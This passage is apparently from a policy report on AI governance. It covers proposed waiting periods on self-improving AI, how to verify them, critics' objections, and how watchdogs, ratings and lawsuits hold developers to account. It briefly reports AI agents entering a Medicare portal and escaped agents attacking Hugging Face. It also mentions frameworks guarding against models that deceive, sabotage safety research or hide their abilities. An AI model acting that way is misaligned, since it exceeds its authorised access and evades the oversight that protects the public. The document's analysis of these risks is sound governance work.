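Amodei wants developers to spend the extra time on better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the science of understanding what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Earlier cases give some idea of how long such work takes. The EU's code of practice suggests 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations of a model. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover that one of its agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, although it covered the company's research as a whole rather than one model.

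A 14-day wait is too short for any of these. A 60-day wait would be long enough for the first two, though barely for the second, and only the 90-day wait is long enough for all three.

But a waiting period doesn't require anyone to do the work. Larkfield could spend 60 days preparing experiments that its newest model would run on day 61. Anthropic's recent delay offers some reassurance, since the company reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But that figure is self-reported, and we can't tell from it how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

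It is unclear whether alignment research would get far enough in an extra year or two. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. A law could partly address this objection by letting the waiting period expire only after an outside body had received the required test results. Amodei's outline lets an agency extend the wait, but extension should be the default when results are missing.

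### Checking that a developer waits

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps its 14-day promise. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the training delay, because Anthropic is the only source for the original date, the new date and the reason for the change. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But investors have no similar assurance about which research a model helps with.

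Embedded evaluators could check whether a developer had observed a waiting period if they could see the records of research jobs that used the new model. Anthropic's current policy already calls for logs of all critical AI development once its models cross the automated-research threshold, so much of the necessary data should exist. Evaluators would need the date training ended and a sample of the jobs from the following days.

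Deciding what counts as capability research would be harder. Suppose Larkfield's researchers use their newest model to make the next one better at following instructions. The next model could be safer, because it would be less likely to attack systems it wasn't supposed to touch, but it could also be more useful to customers. If the company can label such work as safety research, the exemption could let it continue much of its development during the waiting period. An evaluator could decide the doubtful cases, but would need published criteria to do so consistently.

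Developers' public accounts are not a reliable measure of how fast they are moving. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions also limited what METR could publish about the acceleration. A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on the rate of progress, because an evaluator can confirm a date and a list of jobs without publishing research secrets.

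A direct cap on progress would suit the aim better, but nobody has worked out how to apply one. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks keeping humans in control would require such a cap but doesn't know a good way to set it.

### Critics who want developers to stop

Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver has to stop, and Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

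He supposes that only six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add at most 360 to 540 days, which is about the year that Amodei says would make a large difference. But the waits would add that much only if each one delayed the next model by its full length, and the calculation for Larkfield suggests that the real delay would often be much shorter. Häggström is right about the 14 days. The longer wait is a more serious proposal, though on Amodei's reasoning it is near the minimum.

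*It doesn't go nearly far enough* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a ban on self-improving AI. Amodei himself describes full recursive self-improvement as dangerous and ill-advised for any company, which raises the question of why a law should only delay it. One answer is that a waiting period is easier to define, whereas a ban on AI research with "no human involvement" would be easy to evade, because a developer could keep one employee to approve each step without understanding it. But Congress could enact both, with the waiting period covering the partly automated research that the ban left legal.

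Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to the second and fifth principles, which depend on an agency's tests. It applies less to the waiting period, which would be required however well a model did on a safety test.

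Supporters of a ban also have to explain how it would cover other countries. Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and these critics mostly disagree about whether China would join; otherwise, his real objection is that a pause would give up the benefits of AI.

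### Critics who see a gift to rivals

Others complain that the plan would help Amodei's competitors in China, or that it would hurt his competitors at home. One post that Hot Air reproduces accuses Anthropic of missing its own training schedule and then seeking a law to make everyone else wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for developers with large legal teams would protect the incumbents, and that Amodei has no plan for supervising the officials who could block a model.

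The first charge applies less to the waiting period than to most regulation, because the wait would cover only models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A start-up well behind the frontier would not have to wait, and the company that moved fastest would wait most often. Le Pogam's second point is fair and is a reason to require written decisions and give developers a right to appeal to a court. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process but hasn't described one.

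The challenge from China is harder to answer. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days and Chinese developers never slowed, two waits would erase a six-month lead. The more realistic loss of 10 per cent in the Larkfield table would amount to about five weeks a year, but a loss of 40 per cent would amount to nearly five months.

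The same figures show a tension in the proposal. The less a wait sets American developers back in the race, the less time it adds for safety research. A wait could still be worthwhile if people use it to find a flaw in a new model before that model shapes its successors, since that benefit doesn't depend on slowing the whole field.

Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means, with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection against the theft or copying of American models. These measures could preserve some of America's lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to see American talk of pacing as an attempt to stay ahead. The state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook".

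### Chinese developers and open-weight models

China's government shares part of this worry, and its AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. Yet two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map towards AI that rewrites the methods used to improve its successors.

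Chinese developers have made few commitments that would reassure an American company. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul safety commitments, but as of December 2025 METR had not found a published framework from it, and no Chinese developer has signed the EU's code. The Seoul commitments also don't require a waiting period.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. According to Freedom Bunker, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one ranking, the Respan Index. A single index is weak evidence that the gap between Chinese and American models has closed. The index also leaves out the more capable models that American companies use internally, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

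Open weights create a separate problem for a waiting period. Larkfield can keep Heron out of capability research for 60 days because it controls the computers that run the model. If Larkfield published the weights on the first day, any other developer could immediately use Heron to build a successor. A law would therefore have to make developers finish the wait before publishing the weights of a model that advances the frontier. An American law could impose this rule on American companies, but it couldn't recall a model that Moonshot had already published. It could still forbid a large American developer from using such a model to avoid its own wait.

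### What governments have agreed so far

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reports that the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Verifying this would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors can't tell from outside a data centre whether an AI model inside it is designing its successor or answering customers' questions. An agreement on waiting periods would probably need inspectors with access to company records, which neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to welcome.

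The United States and China have taken a smaller step. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. The hotline could help one country warn the other about escaped agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. It doesn't limit how fast either country's developers may go, but officials who regularly exchange warnings might find it easier to negotiate a limit.

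In September, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration that called for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. The declaration itself is not binding. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that Singapore's foreign minister also proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. At an October conference where a UN envoy pressed for shared standards, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that cybersecurity could not be left to slow-moving global frameworks. President Trump had already dismissed the idea of pacing development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

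The AI Futures Project, which earlier published a plan that put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. The United States could test a waiting period on its own developers to find out whether evaluators can check it and how much it delays development. American negotiators would then have a working system to show China and would better understand what they were asking it to accept.

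## What civil society does: ratings, complaints, lawsuits and campaigns

Nonprofits, academics and campaigners can grade companies publicly, accuse them of breaking the law, sue them and help write legislation, but they can't impose a waiting period or any other rule on a developer. How much they achieve depends on what the companies publish and on whether officials or judges take up their complaints.

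### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws and whether its employees can safely report dangers. They used company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave grades from A+ to F in whichever of the six domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

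Three of the six domains appear below. The others are risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
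| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The exact grades are less reliable than the broad groups. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's tables but as a C+ in its text, and the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

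The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They noted that no company had run trials of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also reported OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use".

Anthropic's and Meta's safety frameworks both got full marks on METR's checklist, but the Index's reviewers, who judged quality, gave Anthropic's a B- and Meta's a C-. SaferAI, another nonprofit, publishes its own ratings of the frameworks. It also supplied the Index with framework indicators and the evidence behind them, though not the scores, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than if they were fully independent.

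### Do companies respond to their grades?

Meta is the most likely example of a company improving its safety practices because of a rating. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and running more evaluations. But the institute notes that legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching, which would have given Meta a reason to do the same work without any rating.

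Other evidence also suggests that companies ignore the Index. xAI didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The institute told Anthropic to restore its pledge, and Anthropic hasn't. Anthropic's overall grade was the same C+ as in the winter, so dropping the pledge did little to lower its rating.

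Changes between editions are also hard to interpret, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The survey has had a more direct effect, since companies have used it to disclose practices they hadn't published, including parts of their whistleblowing policies.

### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

A complaint can put more pressure on a company than a grade if the law makes the company's promises binding. About five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it.

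The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

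OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

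OpenAI's answer on timing was weak, because a company that interprets its framework in the same document that announces a release can fit the rule to the model. But OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so an outsider reading the system card couldn't show its conclusion was wrong.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or finding is publicly known. The Midas Project itself can't sue under SB 53.

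Complaints work better when the company needs something from the official who receives them. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits and labour leaders asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets during its planned restructuring. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reports that ten former employees, supported by three Nobel laureates, also petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month.

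OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the first petition "advances serious misconceptions". But ten days earlier, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, it had announced that its nonprofit would keep control. The former employees didn't get the restructuring blocked, but OpenAI had dropped the part they objected to most. Both attorneys general had authority over the charity, so OpenAI had a strong reason to satisfy them.

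### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an immediate order banning the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

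The suit relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to challenge conduct that other laws condemn, even if those laws don't let the plaintiff sue. The nonprofits argue that the companies have violated California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances (harms to the public's health or safety, like pollution from a factory) and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a state law that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

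Private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The claim is plausible in California, whose Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds in 2023. The spending has to serve the group's existing mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

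Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes their executives on the danger of a catastrophe and cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the risk imaginary, but they don't show that a particular model is about to cause harm, which a judge would want to know before issuing an emergency order.

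In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported lawyers' doubts about such a suit. A California judge can decline a section 17200 case if deciding it would mean doing a regulator's job. Supervising a freeze at five companies would come close to that, because someone would have to measure capability and decide whether to allow a safer model that also scored better on benchmarks. The founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund seems to recognise this. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports his view that a suspension needs government inspections and a clear definition of the work that must stop. The order also wouldn't bind Chinese developers or any American company outside the five.

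The case is at an early stage. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, notes that nothing changes for users unless a court issues an order.

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same statute over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He has the stronger case, because the attack has already happened and he doesn't have to show any loss of his own. OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

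Other states have sued. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight more states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can align them with human values. Florida's request was still pending in November.

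In September, by contrast, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down, which they say breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The companies could therefore lose both cases without facing contradictory duties, because obeying a court order is not an agreement between rivals.

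### Drafting bills and defending them

Outside groups had more influence on SB 53 before it became law than the Midas Project has had since. Encode was one of three organisations that sponsored the bill. In California, sponsoring a bill means bringing it to a legislator and supporting it through the legislative process.

Civil society groups didn't control the bill's final terms. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee added capability thresholds, following the report of the governor's expert group, and limited the heavier duties to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The final law raised that figure to $500 million, so those duties apply to fewer companies.

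Opponents of New York's RAISE Act had far more money to spend than its supporters. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, the assemblymember who was the bill's lead sponsor. Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised more than $100 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, ran the campaign. At the time, the bill would have banned the release of "high-risk models", but the amended law has no such ban. This doesn't prove that the money caused the change.

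Groups without that kind of money can still campaign together. In June 2026 more than 130 of them asked Congress to reject a bill that would have frozen state AI rules for three years. Common Dreams' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) quotes their argument that states had deliberately harmonised the few laws they had passed.

A nonprofit can also supply the idea behind a law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued for a California bill on voluntary panels to test AI systems, saying other states could copy it and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal" (California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*). California enacted a version of it as SB 813, and the federal FRONTIER Act would license verifiers too. The idea spread further than most campaigns' ideas do, perhaps because companies found it acceptable.

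### The Dumfries House Principles

Some groups bring the companies together instead of opposing them. In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran confidential discussions afterwards. This led to the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sent executives.

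Mynet's *İngiltere Kralı 3. Charles bu sözlerle duyurdu!* reports that the ten principles are all voluntary and non-binding. They describe AI as an engine of progress, call for prudence at the frontier and fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and leave the most important decisions to people. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

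The most specific line The National quotes is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If a software company builds a hospital scheduling tool on Heron and the tool deletes patient records, this principle implies that Larkfield can't put all the blame on the software company. But it includes no method for dividing the cost, and nobody has the job of setting each party's share.

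The Principles are therefore weaker than the White House Accord, which at least calls for an outside auditor and a board committee. A developer could endorse them without changing anything. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers still had to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The Principles' main value may be diplomatic, because the British government wants to use its G20 presidency to gather countries willing to regulate AI. It can now point to a text that the companies helped write.

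### What outsiders need lawyers for

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card because both were public. Outside groups usually need a legal procedure to see unpublished documents.

Freedom of information law covers government records, but it can't make a company open its own files. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the law to request the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models before release, then sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The group wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the framework had.

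A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over relevant documents through discovery, the stage at which each side must share them. But a plaintiff normally has to survive the defendant's first attempts to have the case dismissed before reaching that stage. Even officials, who have much more leverage than a nonprofit with two lawyers, struggle to get documents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been open with investigators.

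Companies can use discovery against their critics too. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits in 2025, including Encode and the Midas Project, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Answering a subpoena costs money and can expose the people who gave information to a group.

It is risky for a watchdog group to promise its sources confidentiality. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover a leak to a watchdog. Lawyer-client privilege protects an employee who seeks legal advice from a lawyer, but generally not one who sends documents to a campaigner. A group that wants inside information therefore needs a lawyer before it first talks to a source.

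### Whose interests do these groups represent?

Many AI safety groups depend on a few rich donors. The Future of Life Institute got much of its endowment from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest funders, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Groups may avoid subjects that might annoy their donors, even if the donors never tell them to. Other groups depend on AI companies for access, as METR does when it works inside them.

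Their defenders can point out that the industry's political funds are much richer, and that a reader can check a complaint like the Midas Project's without trusting whoever paid for it. That is a good defence of arguments from public documents, but a weaker one of ratings, because readers have to trust the graders' judgment. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Her views don't make her grades wrong, but a company she has lobbied against may reasonably discount them.

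Ratings can also reward paperwork. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes, including the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Meta could raise its D+ in this domain to Anthropic's B+ without making any of its models safer. That would add about 2 points to its domain score and a sixth of that to its overall score, which would rise from 1.32 to about 1.65.

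The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety. It does try to look beyond documents, and gave xAI a failing grade on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Outside ratings will probably favour companies that write a lot until somebody independent can check what they write.

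Critics also say that nobody elected these groups. That objection is weak against ratings and petitions, which leave the decision to someone else, and it applies to the companies' lobbyists too. It is more serious for the November lawsuit, in which four organisations want a judge to freeze the most advanced work of five companies. The plaintiffs have also called on Congress to enact a freeze, which would give it a democratic basis, but say they need a court's protection in the meantime.

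The groups also want different things, so an official can't learn what the public wants by consulting one campaign. The protesters who blocked an entrance to Anthropic's Manhattan offices on 9 November were worried about the financial risks of its share sale, not about its models escaping.

### What policy could give them

The EU's code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to certain models. An American law could do the same and protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith testing. It could also let vetted researchers request records, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for data held by the largest online platforms. Vetting would have to consider security, since some of the records would help an attacker.

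Better public filings would help groups that can't get such access. Before a release, a developer could be required to list each threshold the model has reached, each safeguard the developer's framework requires as a result, and any safeguard it has decided doesn't apply. Under that requirement, OpenAI would have had to explain its reading of the autonomy condition before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. California could also publish, after a delay, redacted versions of its confidential summaries on internal use.

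A lawsuit by xAI could put such filings at risk. The company argues that a California law requiring summaries of training data violates its First Amendment right to free speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to a federal appeals court. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling that applied the strictest constitutional test could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed a brief asking for a more lenient test and arguing that transparency is the minimum that AI regulation should provide.

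Standards bodies could reserve voting seats for outside groups. The seats would need funding, because technical committees take months of expert time that companies can pay for and most nonprofits can't. The EU, for example, pays for a consumer organisation, ANEC, to take part in European standard-setting. The groups should also be free to discuss disagreements in public, because otherwise a seat could become a way to keep critics quiet.

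Public money could reduce civil society groups' dependence on a few donors. If developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $10 million a year, which is what an affiliate of Leading the Future said it would spend on a single advertising campaign for federal preemption. Neither the developers nor the officials whom the groups criticise should choose who gets the money. California's utilities regulator offers a partial model. It orders utilities to compensate groups that have made a substantial contribution to its decisions. A similar rule for AI could pay groups for useful evidence even when the regulator disagreed with them.
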